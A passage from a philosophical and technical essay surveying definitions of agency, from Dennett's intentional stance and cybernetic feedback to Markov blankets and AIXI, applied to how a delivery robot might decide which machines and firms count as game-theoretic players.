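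The theory also seems to ask too much of simple agents. Most of its supporters take beliefs and desires to be internal states that represent the world, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. That would exclude dogs, which a delivery robot needs to distinguish from inanimate objects. Supporters can reply that the theory covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds, but then it doesn't help the robot recognise the simpler kinds. Pacherie (2026) says in *Agency* that philosophers who start from intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Even to apply the theory to sophisticated machines, the robot would have to know which of their internal states count as beliefs, and philosophers of mind are still deeply divided on that.

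### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined believers through prediction. To take the intentional stance towards something is to assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For Dennett, predicting something's behaviour reliably and well in this way is enough to show that it has beliefs and desires.

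Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other methods of prediction. We take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behavior from its material and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we predict it from what its maker built it to do. A chess program is very hard to predict from its circuits, but anyone who knows chess can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win. The intentional stance also works for a thermostat but is hardly useful. We could say that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but we can predict just as much from knowing that it turns on below 20 degrees.

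One objection is that this makes agency depend on the observer. Dennett answered it in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. Enthusiasts have shown how to build a working computer from these cells, so the grid could in principle run a chess program. An observer could predict the grid by updating every cell, or could predict the program's next move with a tiny fraction of the work by assuming that it wants to win. An observer who only updated cells would predict every detail correctly but miss this real pattern.

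These shorter descriptions usually get a few details wrong. Dennett accepted that two observers might describe the same person with different patterns, each pattern having different errors, and that no deeper fact would show one of them to be correct.

Ned Block objected in a 1981 paper that behaviour can't settle what is going on inside a system. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Their machine finds a conversation on the list that begins like the current one and gives the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but it only looks things up, so Block thought it about as intelligent as a toaster. If he is right, a system can behave exactly as if it had beliefs without having any.

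Nobody could build such a machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that talks well must therefore do something cleverer than look up whole conversations. But Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, and his objection still has many supporters as an argument about minds.

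Whether an opponent thinks or only looks up its moves in a table, as Block's machine does, matters less in game theory. A player's strategy there is itself a table, with an entry for every situation in which the player might have to move, so someone playing against Block's machine faces the same moves as someone playing against a thinking opponent with the same strategy. But somebody chose the machine's entries. If its moves turn out to be hostile, reasoning with the machine is useless, and it makes more sense to look for its programmers.

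*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) raises two objections to the intentional stance. It argues that predicting a system is a separate task from explaining how it works, and that what the stance finds depends on how much agency the observer assumes beforehand. The first objection matters to a scientist who wants to know what an action is, but a robot on a pavement only needs to predict what others will do. The second matters for the robot too, because an observer who expects only simple goal-seeking may never notice that a machine has begun to choose its own goals.

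### Goal-seeking through feedback

Engineers wanted a definition that used no mental vocabulary. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow described purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a goal. Their work helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, in which a system compares its current state with the goal and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this, as does a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's engine.

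A great advantage of this account is that an observer can test it from outside. An observer can check whether a machine is heading for a charging point by blocking its path and seeing whether it goes round. If the observer opens a window, the thermostat turns the heating on. The rock in the drainpipe fails this kind of test, because it won't roll back if a flood dislodges it.

However, a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed from any side, and nobody thinks the ball is seeking anything. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the correction be independent of the disturbance. In the bowl, the ball's displacement determines the force that brings it back. In a heated room, an open window doesn't by itself make the boiler fire, and an engineer could disconnect the thermostat while leaving everything else unchanged. Nagel's requirement excludes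 the ball but not the float valve in a toilet cistern. Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that defining goal-seeking by feedback also excludes some real cases of it. People search for things that don't exist, such as the philosopher's stone, and no feedback from the goal can be guiding them.

Later definitions in AI often add requirements to exclude the simplest devices. Bent requires a lasting effect on the environment, pursuit of goals through several planned steps, and a memory of the environment's state that persists between interactions. A thermostat doesn't plan, so it doesn't qualify. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to give each system a profile over seven capacities instead of drawing a line. The capacities are representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive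 light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, rates low overall, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see no good reason not to call either one an agent, as long as we remember the limits of its profile. The robot can learn more from a profile than from a yes or no, but it still needs a way to decide whether to add the vacuum cleaner to the list of players.

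### Minimal agency

All the definitions so far assume we know which thing we are asking about and whose goals count. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argued that a definition should explain both. It described an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment, and drew three conditions from this.

The first is individuality. Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings, because if it needed an observer to do this, and the observer were also an agent, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. An observer can call a desk, a lamp and a pen a single "workplace" system, for example, but the grouping exists only for the observer's convenience. A living cell distinguishes itself by continually producing its own membrane. A robot's body holds together,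 but Barandiaran and colleagues consider it a unit only because its designers and users treat it as one.

The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent and not the environment is the source of the activity. This is harder to define than it looks. We might say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still doing something. We might look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes around it, but someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it go through nearly the same motions for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, which they express like this:

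- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), during some interval T

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the agent and the environment each change the other. The third describes the asymmetry in how p, the part of Q that the agent can alter, changes, and only the agent's own state appears on the right-hand side. The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity causes the rest of the motion, whereas the bird keeps making small changes to the angle of its wings. An agent is a system that makes such changes repeatedly, though not necessarily all the time.

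The last condition is normativity, which means that the system must be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body but don't aim at anything, and a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, so neither meets the condition. A bacterium that swims away from food has failed, because it needs the food to go on existing, and it has this need whether or not anyone is watching. A kitten that its mother pulls close to keep warm has a need of its own met, but the mother does the pulling, so the kitten isn't the agent in this interaction.

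A bacterium swimming towards food meets all the conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues think even simpler protocells may too. They build their full definition from such cases: an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

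The definition answers the question "whose goals?" better than its rivals do, but it works poorly for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes that artificial systems don't have even minimal agency, since none of them maintains itself through metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and take it as a measure of how far artificial agents still have to go. The definition would be a poor guide for the delivery robot, because it would count bacteria as agents but not a trading program that predicts a rival's bids and undercuts them.

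### How the definitions sort the five cases

The table gives the most natural verdict of each definition.

| | Standard theory | Intentional stance | Goal-seeking by feedback | Minimal agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in the drainpipe | No | No: physics predicts it as well | No: it corrects nothing | No |
| Thermostat | No | Barely: its design predicts it as well | Yes | No: its maker set the norm |
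| Trained policy that no longer learns | Disputed: does it have beliefs? | Yes, where a goal predicts it in new situations | Yes, if it corrects its course | No |
| Language model with tools | Disputed: does it have beliefs? | Yes, to the extent that its aims are coherent | Yes, while it checks results and tries again | No |
| Firm | Only if a group can have intentions | Yes | Yes | Arguable: it must earn to survive, but law and custom mark it off |

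The rock is the only case on which all the definitions agree, and none of them counts it as an agent. Each definition depends in some way on what would happen if things were different, so a good fit isn't enough by itself. The rock fits the pipe so well that an observer who saw only the dry end might well conclude that someone had made it as a plug.

Whether the language model counts as an agent depends largely on how steadily it pursues an aim. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats being usefully described in terms of beliefs and goals as essentially equivalent to adapting robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He points out that language models may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt, and that further training and access to tools make them pursue goals more effectively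 over longer periods. So whether a model counts as an agent may differ between two products that use it, or between a short task and a long one.

Demski expected definitions of agency to be brittle, and the table partly supports this. The definitions agree on the easy cases and diverge on trained policies and language models, the artificial partners an AI system is most likely to meet. But they were built for different purposes. The standard theory helps us decide whom to hold responsible, and minimal agency is part of a theory of life. Their disagreement would be a serious problem for the robot only if they were all meant to define a player.

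### Whether agency depends on the observer

There may be no single correct definition of an agent, because there may be no observer-independent fact about what counts as one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to measure it. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, but treat having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it as separate properties, and argue that each property depends on such a choice.

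What counts as an individual agent depends on where we draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is using it for. Similarly, if a program learns through a neural network, we can count the whole network as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of the world that supplies their input. Some of the quantities engineers compute for an agent, including its best policy, can change with this choice.

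Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables we use to describe the causes. A bird flapping its wings is a source of action in a way that a wrecking ball knocking down a wall is not. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use a causal definition by Zachary Kenton and others, who note that their method finds agents only relative to the variables in the model. The same system can count as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another.

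Whether a system has a goal depends on which goals we take seriously. We can say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing, has the same problem. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because a system that gains nothing either way has no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers therefore always need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose among the rewards that fit.

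Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A trained policy that no longer learns is adaptive in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense that its output for a given input can change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which combines these properties, also depends on a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work.

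The argument shows that we have to choose, but not that every choice is equally good, although Abel and colleagues do call the choices arbitrary. Suppose the robot has watched another machine turn left or right at ten junctions, and the machine took the shorter way to a certain depot at nine of them. If the machine's reward is always zero, it has no preference between turns, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences is equally likely and the observed one had a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If it wants to reach the depot and takes the shorter way 90 per cent of the time, the probability of the same sequence was 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9 per cent, some forty times higher. Both hypotheses are consistent with what the robot saw, but only the second helps it predict the machine's next turn. The rock that wants to roll downhill fails for a different reason, which is that the supposed wish predicts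 nothing that gravity doesn't already predict.

Someone who wants to predict a system therefore has a reason to prefer some frames to others. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing a frame, and credit Dennett with the idea. Someone with another purpose may reasonably choose a different frame. After a collision, an insurer may treat a robot and its remote supervisor as one party, while an engineer looking for a faulty sensor treats them as two systems. Speed also depends on the frame. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and neither fact is arbitrary. But physicists can convert a speed measured on the train into one measured on the platform, and nobody has yet given a rule for converting a judgement of agency from one frame to another.

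Some physicists go much further in making agency relative to how we describe a system. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) defines an agent, within a given account, as a system that acts on the others for reasons the account leaves out. If we study how a gas heats up under pressure, a person pushing a piston and a wind pushing air down a mountainside are both agents, because we ignore what made them push. Rovelli reserves the term "independent agent" for systems such as people, whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, give a stricter definition, in which an agent must process information to build a model of its surroundings and use that model in later interactions. They accept that whether a system is an agent still depends on how we describe it. An atom can qualify if we describe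 it as a structure of particles, but not as a single unit.

This is a serious problem in games, because two players can adopt different frames. Suppose the delivery robot treats the third firm's fleet as one agent and expects the whole fleet to remember a defection, while the fleet's controller treats each of the delivery firm's robots as a separate agent and punishes only the one that defected. Each description may predict well enough for the side using it. But the two sides have different lists of players, so they are modeling different games, and an equilibrium of one might not be an equilibrium of the other.

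### Attempts at an observer-independent criterion

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) rejects frame-dependence in a footnote, on the grounds that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. This objection describes a consequence of frame-dependence without showing that the view is false, and the example of speed suggests that a property can be both relative and objective. The paper's more substantial reply is its attempt to supply a criterion for agency that does not depend on an observer.

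They look at how a system turns its input I into its response R, leaving aside random noise, and distinguish three classes:

- In Class I, R(t) = α(t) × I(t). The system may scale its input up or down, but has no memory.
- In Class II, R(t) = T[I(t)]. The system may transform its input thoroughly and remember past inputs, but the rule T never changes.
- In Class III, R(t) = T(t)[I(t)], and the next rule, T(t+1), depends on the present rule and the present response. The system changes its own rule as it goes along.

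According to Kagan and colleagues, only a Class III system can be an agent, though not every Class III system is one. They simulated one example of each class, in order: a simple thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received in the past), and a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity in response to its recent activity. When they fed each one a regular wave and plotted output against input, the switch produced straight lines, the plain memristor kept retracing the same loop, and the adaptive memristor's loop slowly drifted. An engineer could look for this drift in a device or a dish of nerve cells without having to work out the system's goals.

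The classification still depends on a choice of frame, however, because we have to decide what counts as a rule and what counts as memory. If we count any Class III system's current rule as part of its memory, the system becomes Class II, because it then has two rules that never change, one for responding and one for updating the memory. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity follows a fixed equation, just as the plain memristor's internal state does, but Kagan and colleagues call a change in the sensitivity a change of rule and a change in the internal state a change of state. Abel and colleagues called adaptivity relative because it depends on this choice. Even the thermostat is hard to place. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or off.

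Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi look for a criterion of agency in what causes a system's actions. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense that debates about free will assume. They focus on the fourth. They start from supervenience, the relation in which a higher-level property can't change unless something at a lower level changes too. For example, a crowd's average height can't change unless somebody's height changes or somebody joins or leaves. If the higher level only follows the lower level in this way, it is hard to see how it could cause anything. They propose a system with several such higher-level properties and an index that determines how they combine at each moment. The lower level doesn't fix the index, so the index can follow its own laws. Feedback control then moves the lower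 level towards the target the higher level sets, and in this sense the system starts its own actions.

In a real machine, though, the index has to be stored somewhere, such as in a memory chip. If we count the chip as part of the lower level, the index depends on the lower level. So a critic can say that this criterion, too, can't be applied until someone chooses what belongs to which level. Both criteria would also require the robot to examine the inside of every machine it meets.

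Neither would identify players anyway. A chess program with fixed parameters and no memory between moves is at most Class II and has no influence over its own goals, but it will still exploit an opponent's careless move.

### What a player has to be

In game theory, a player needs only alternatives and payoffs. In practice, having payoffs means that its choices are consistent enough to represent by numbers. For example, a player who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. This definition is close to the intentional stance, and it includes firms and trading programs without requiring us to decide whether they have minds. But a thermostat also has consistent choices, since it "prefers" 20 degrees to 15, and nobody needs game theory to deal with a thermostat.

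One modest candidate definition is that a player is any system whose policy depends on what it expects your policy to be. If b is the system's expectation about your policy and π(b) is the policy it adopts in response, then the system is a player if there are two expectations b and b′ for which π(b) and π(b′) differ. The armed pursuer is a player because he goes to the bridge where he expects the fugitive, while the cobras are not, since they stay where they are. The definition also fits the programs that read source code. FairBot is a player because it decides by what it can prove about its opponent, while CooperateBot and the engraved rock are not players. The definition does not require consciousness, metabolism or the ability to learn.

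This definition includes some systems we would rather exclude. Consider a lift that forecasts when people will arrive and waits at the busiest floor. Its policy depends on what it expects people to do, but it plans around them as it would around any regular physical event. It doesn't model them as forecasting its own behaviour. Threats and promises would not affect it, and it would not retaliate against someone who repeatedly misled its forecasts. To exclude the lift, we could require that a player have beliefs about other players' beliefs. Ward makes this ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, a condition of being a person, in addition to being an agent. That would be a demanding requirement for everything a robot might usefully cooperate with.

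The candidate definition also excludes some systems that should count as agents. A rational player in a single prisoner's dilemma defects whatever it expects the other player to do, so in that game it looks just like a machine that can only defect. The two would differ on the narrow ramp, where the rational player's best move depends on what it expects the other robot to do. So we have to apply the test over a range of games, not only the one in progress. A player that has bound itself to carry out a threat presents a similar problem. It no longer responds to anything, although it bound itself because of its expectations about its target.

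Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to biology in the 1970s, doesn't require players to have expectations. Animals inherit their strategies, and those whose strategies do well leave more offspring. Over many generations, the population's strategies come to depend on one another, even if no animal anticipates anything. A trained policy that no longer learns resembles such an animal. Suppose a driving policy learned to edge forward because the simulated pedestrians in its training always stepped back when it did. If the pedestrians had stayed put, it would have learned something else. A pedestrian who stays put today can't change that policy, but pedestrians collectively can if the developers retrain it on this year's encounters. Whether the policy counts as a player therefore depends on whether we consider a single crossing or several years of crossings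 and retraining.

The candidate definition's most awkward omission is tit-for-tat. A machine hard-coded to copy its partner's last move has one fixed policy and no expectations, so the definition classes it as a device. Yet the delivery robot does well by cooperating with this machine and badly by always defecting, exactly as it would against a thinking player who had chosen the same strategy.

The candidate definition has a problem because it does not distinguish between a system whose behaviour depends on what you do and one whose policy depends on what it expects you to do.

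| | Does its behaviour depend on what you do? | Does its policy depend on what it expects of you? | What can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock engraved "I cooperate" | No | No | Nothing you do in the game |
| Machine hard-coded with tit-for-tat | Yes | No | Reciprocity |
| Forecasting lift | Yes, through its records | Yes | Regular habits |
| Driving policy trained among pedestrians | Yes | Only when its developers retrain it | Your moves now; everyone's moves over years |
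| Rival firm | Yes | Yes | Reciprocity, threats, promises and negotiation |

Different results about cooperation need different definitions of an agent. For reciprocity in repeated games, it is enough that the other system's later behaviour depends on yours. Threats and promises work only on a system that forms expectations and acts on them. To choose among equilibria or to bargain, you also need to know the other system's payoffs, so you need a description of it in terms of goals that predicts its behaviour well. None of these results requires the system to have beliefs in the standard theory's sense or to maintain itself as a cell does. The robot can therefore use much of game theory without settling the disputed entries in the earlier table.

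The difference between a player and a device still matters, because the two may behave differently when circumstances change. If both machines know that this is their last meeting, a player that had been using tit-for-tat has a reason to defect, while the hard-coded machine keeps copying the other's last move. And if both firms would do better under a new rule for the ramp, the delivery firm would have to propose it to the hard-coded machine's programmers, since the machine itself can't consider a proposal.

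## Drawing boundaries and counting agents

The delivery robot has to choose which thing to assess before it can apply any definition of an agent. It could treat each of the third firm's robots as a candidate, or treat the whole fleet and the server that steers it as a single candidate. The 2021 thread in which Demski wrote about agent pointers was largely a dispute about whether such boundaries objectively exist.

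One participant thought that anyone can divide a world into an agent and an environment, and gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agent follows a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and the environment follows a rule p(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′. An experimenter can keep the agent and replace the environment. The participant cited a theorem that an experimenter who can replace the environment at will, and see which policy the agent follows in each one, can recover the agent's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The theorem assumes that every environment has the same finite sets of states and actions, and that the agent always follows the best policy.

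Another participant replied that agents and environments exist only in our models of the world. A person's atoms constantly interact with the atoms around them, so the idea of moving the person into a different world is a useful fiction. Anyone who asks "what am I optimising for?" will also struggle to say where "I" ends. The participant called this view a strong intuition and had no proof of it.

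The defender of boundaries accepted that they are part of our models but answered that all definitions are. A goal has to be the goal of something, so people who discuss a system's goal have already drawn a boundary around the system. The defender suggested drawing a boundary in a small simulated world, working out which goals would fit, and repeating this with other boundaries to see whether any patterns match our idea of an agent.

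The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because the theorem recovers a goal only after someone has chosen a boundary. The pavement robot, for example, had a remote supervisor who took over at crossings. If we draw the boundary around the robot alone, the supervisor's commands are part of its environment, and the robot's goal at a crossing is to obey them. If we include the supervisor, the combined system's goal is to make the delivery. Both goals fit the behaviour, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either boundary.

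### What AIXI's hard boundary costs

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, shows what happens when a theory fixes the boundary in advance. At each step t, AIXI chooses the action

aₜ = argmaxₐ Σ_ν w(ν | hₜ) · V_ν(hₜ, a)

Here hₜ is the history of AIXI's actions, observations and rewards so far. The sum runs over every environment ν that a computer program could simulate. The weight w(ν | hₜ) is the probability AIXI assigns to ν given this history, starting from a prior that favours short programs. V_ν(hₜ, a) is the reward AIXI expects in ν, up to its planning horizon, if it takes action a now and keeps planning in the same way.

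*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls agents of this kind "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and affect it only through fixed channels. Similarly, someone playing a video game sees it through the screen and acts on it through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter her brain.

The drawback is that AIXI can't consider the possibility that some object in the world is the machine doing its thinking. Every environment on its list is computable, but AIXI isn't, so none of those environments contains AIXI. The arbitrary planning horizon that Demski disliked has the same cause. If AIXI predicted its future self as it predicts everything else, its environment would include something uncomputable.

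A worse consequence for agent pointers is that AIXI's list of environments doesn't contain a second AIXI either, because that one is uncomputable too. If two of them met in a game, neither could represent its opponent exactly, although both are supposed to be ideal reasoners.

Real AI systems are computable, so they avoid this problem. However, many designs still assume fixed channels, and that assumption fails in ordinary situations. For example, a software agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own instructions, in which case part of the agent is also part of the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* adds that a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

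### Markov blankets

Instead of fixing the boundary in advance, we could look for it in data. The most developed proposal uses Markov blankets, which Judea Pearl introduced as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. For an agent, researchers usually divide everything into four groups, shown here for the delivery robot:

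- internal variables, such as the contents of its memory;
- sensory variables, such as camera readings and incoming messages;
- active variables, such as commands to the wheels;
- external variables, which are everything else.

The sensory and active variables together make up the blanket. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the condition they must meet, which in words is

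p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

This means that once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. Suppose a pedestrian is in front of the robot half the time, the camera correctly registers whether one is there 90 per cent of the time, and the memory correctly stores the camera's reading 95 per cent of the time. If we look only at the memory and find "pedestrian", the chance that a pedestrian is there is 86 per cent. If we already know that the camera registered a pedestrian, the chance is 90 per cent whatever the memory contains. Sensory receptors and muscles form the blanket of a brain, and the cell membrane forms the blanket of a bacillus.

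The idea became prominent through the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that anything that persists has a Markov blanket and behaves as if it were minimising surprise. Finding such a blanket also gives us the policy a game theorist needs, the rule by which the thing responds to its surroundings. This policy is the probability of each active state given the past sensory states.

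Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, go further and define types of object by their blankets. Two objects are of the same type if their blankets behave in the same way over time, whatever is inside them. They note that this makes an object's type relative to its environment. On a street where nobody ever defects, a robot that plays tit-for-tat and a device that always cooperates could have identical blankets, and would then count as the same type, even though it would be useful for the delivery robot to tell them apart.

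### An algorithm that looks for blankets

Most work on the free energy principle assumes that somebody has already identified the blanket. Finding one is hard because there are far too many. If each element of a system interacts only with its neighbours, every element at every moment has a blanket, and so does any connected group of elements. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a criterion, which is to prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm works roughly like this:

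1. Start with measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at 200 points along a fuse.
2. Assume that a few hidden variables summarise the environment, the boundary and the object, and that the environment and the object affect each other only through the boundary.
3. Estimate a label for each element at each moment: "environment", "boundary" or "object". An element may change its label, but it can't pass from object to environment without being boundary in between.
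4. Use the labels to re-estimate the hidden variables, use those to re-estimate the labels, and repeat. Then adjust the rules by which the variables and labels change, and start again.
5. Run the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the run with the best score. The score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

The moving labels are the main advance, since earlier methods tied a blanket to fixed components. Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulations. One was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end flies off. An older method with fixed blankets found a single object centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment. Balls were labelled as the boundary only at the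 instant they collided, so the boundary was empty most of the time. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball was the object on one side of them and the environment on the other.

On the burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and it stopped labelling anything as the object when the flame went out. Some runs picked out the burnt stretch of fuse instead, but they scored lower. Another simulation was the Lorenz attractor, in which a point moves chaotically, circling one region for a while and then another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other, so it had distinguished two phases of motion in a simulation that contained only one thing.

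In the remaining simulation, the most relevant to counting, a soup of particles gathered into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grew rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: the disordered soup, the early membrane, the later membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. A biologist would probably count one cell with two parts. The algorithm gave the membrane a new label when its behaviour changed, so the labels track ways of behaving, whereas a robot would need to track individuals to recognise the machine that defected yesterday.

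Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this version divides systems sensibly but is no good for prediction. It assumes linear dynamics, so it treats anything nonlinear as noise, and when new observations stop, its labels drift towards being equally probable.

### What critics say about blankets

One objection was that no fixed set of components can be the blanket of a flame or a living thing, because both move and exchange matter with their surroundings. The fuse simulation is a reasonable answer to this.

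Real boundaries also leak information, so the obvious repair is to accept a boundary if, once we know the blanket, the inside carries less than some threshold ε of information about the outside. The choice of ε then affects how many agents we find. Suppose an observer can see the third firm's robots but not the radio messages from their controller. One robot's internal state will then help predict what the others do, even after accounting for its visible inputs and movements. With a strict threshold, the boundary around a single robot fails and the observer has to draw a larger one around the fleet, whereas a loose threshold lets each robot count as an agent. If the observer could see the radio messages and counted them as sensory variables, each robot might pass even the strict test. The delivery robot can't look inside other machines, so it would have to guess at their internal states to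 apply the test.

Other critics doubt that many systems have blankets. Researchers had often assumed that a blanket appears wherever the inside and the outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces this assumption to networks without feedback loops and finds that blankets are hard to obtain in two standard models of systems out of equilibrium. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), whose lead author is Ramstead, accepts that blankets are rare or hard to construct in small systems but argues that essentially all large ones have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows, although the proof uses "soft" blankets, which are not completely sealed.

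This reply may save the theory, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is hardly evidence of agency. None of Beck and Ramstead's simulations contained anything a game theorist would call a player.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) objects to inferring a real boundary from a Markov blanket. It distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between agents and the world. In a summary of the paper, co-author Baltieri (2021) explains that the metaphysical conclusions people have drawn from Friston blankets need metaphysical premises as well as mathematics. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), a commentary on the paper, argues that even someone who accepts Friston blankets has reason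 to doubt that they serve the purpose their supporters intend.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answered that both kinds of Markov blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He also denied making a metaphysical claim. In his view, a blanket is a scientist's model of a boundary, and we judge it by the evidence like any other model. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, took a middle position, proposing a continuum of readings from mere tool to real boundary.

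The delivery robot can accept Ramstead's answer, since it needs only a model that predicts well. But under that answer, blankets can't settle the 2021 dispute by showing where agents really end, and the robot still needs a further test of whether a bounded thing is an agent. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a preprint with small simulations, Tsiokos (2026) proposes one part of such a test, which is that different choices at the boundary must lead to measurably different futures outside it. In one of his control cases, a system follows a fixed schedule set from outside. An observer who mistakes the schedule for a choice credits the system with one bit of control, when the correct figure is zero.

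Markov blankets can also be nested. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes how things with blankets can assemble into a larger thing with a blanket of its own, as cells form an animal. If cells, people and firms all have boundaries, finding boundaries won't tell us how many agents there are.

### Copies of one program

Counting agents is harder with software, because one program can run in many places at once. *Embedded Agency* discusses whether a robot should act as if its decision also controlled a second robot with the same source code and the same experiences. The answer depends on whether the first robot draws the boundary of "itself" around one robot or both.

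Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, asks what a robot should do in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that almost always makes the same choice. If the twins match with probability q, whichever choice one of them makes, then a robot that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting, using the payoffs from the narrow path. Cooperation is better if q is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A robot that considers only what its choice causes will defect even if q is 99 per cent. The twins can therefore behave like one player or like two, depending on the decision theory their designers gave them.

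Running the same program isn't enough to make copies one player, since they may serve different people. Conitzer discusses a network of self-driving cars whose designers could separate the cars' goals, their information, or both. A game theorist would describe the possible designs differently:

| | The cars share all their data | Each car keeps its data private |
|---|---|---|
| All cars have the same goal | One player with many bodies | A team whose members know different things |
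| Each car serves its owner | Several players with the same information | Several players with private information |

There are ordinary reasons for each design. For example, people may be more willing to buy a car that puts its occupants first, and privacy rules may forbid pooling data from the cars. Someone watching the traffic would see the same cars in all four cases.

### Successive instances

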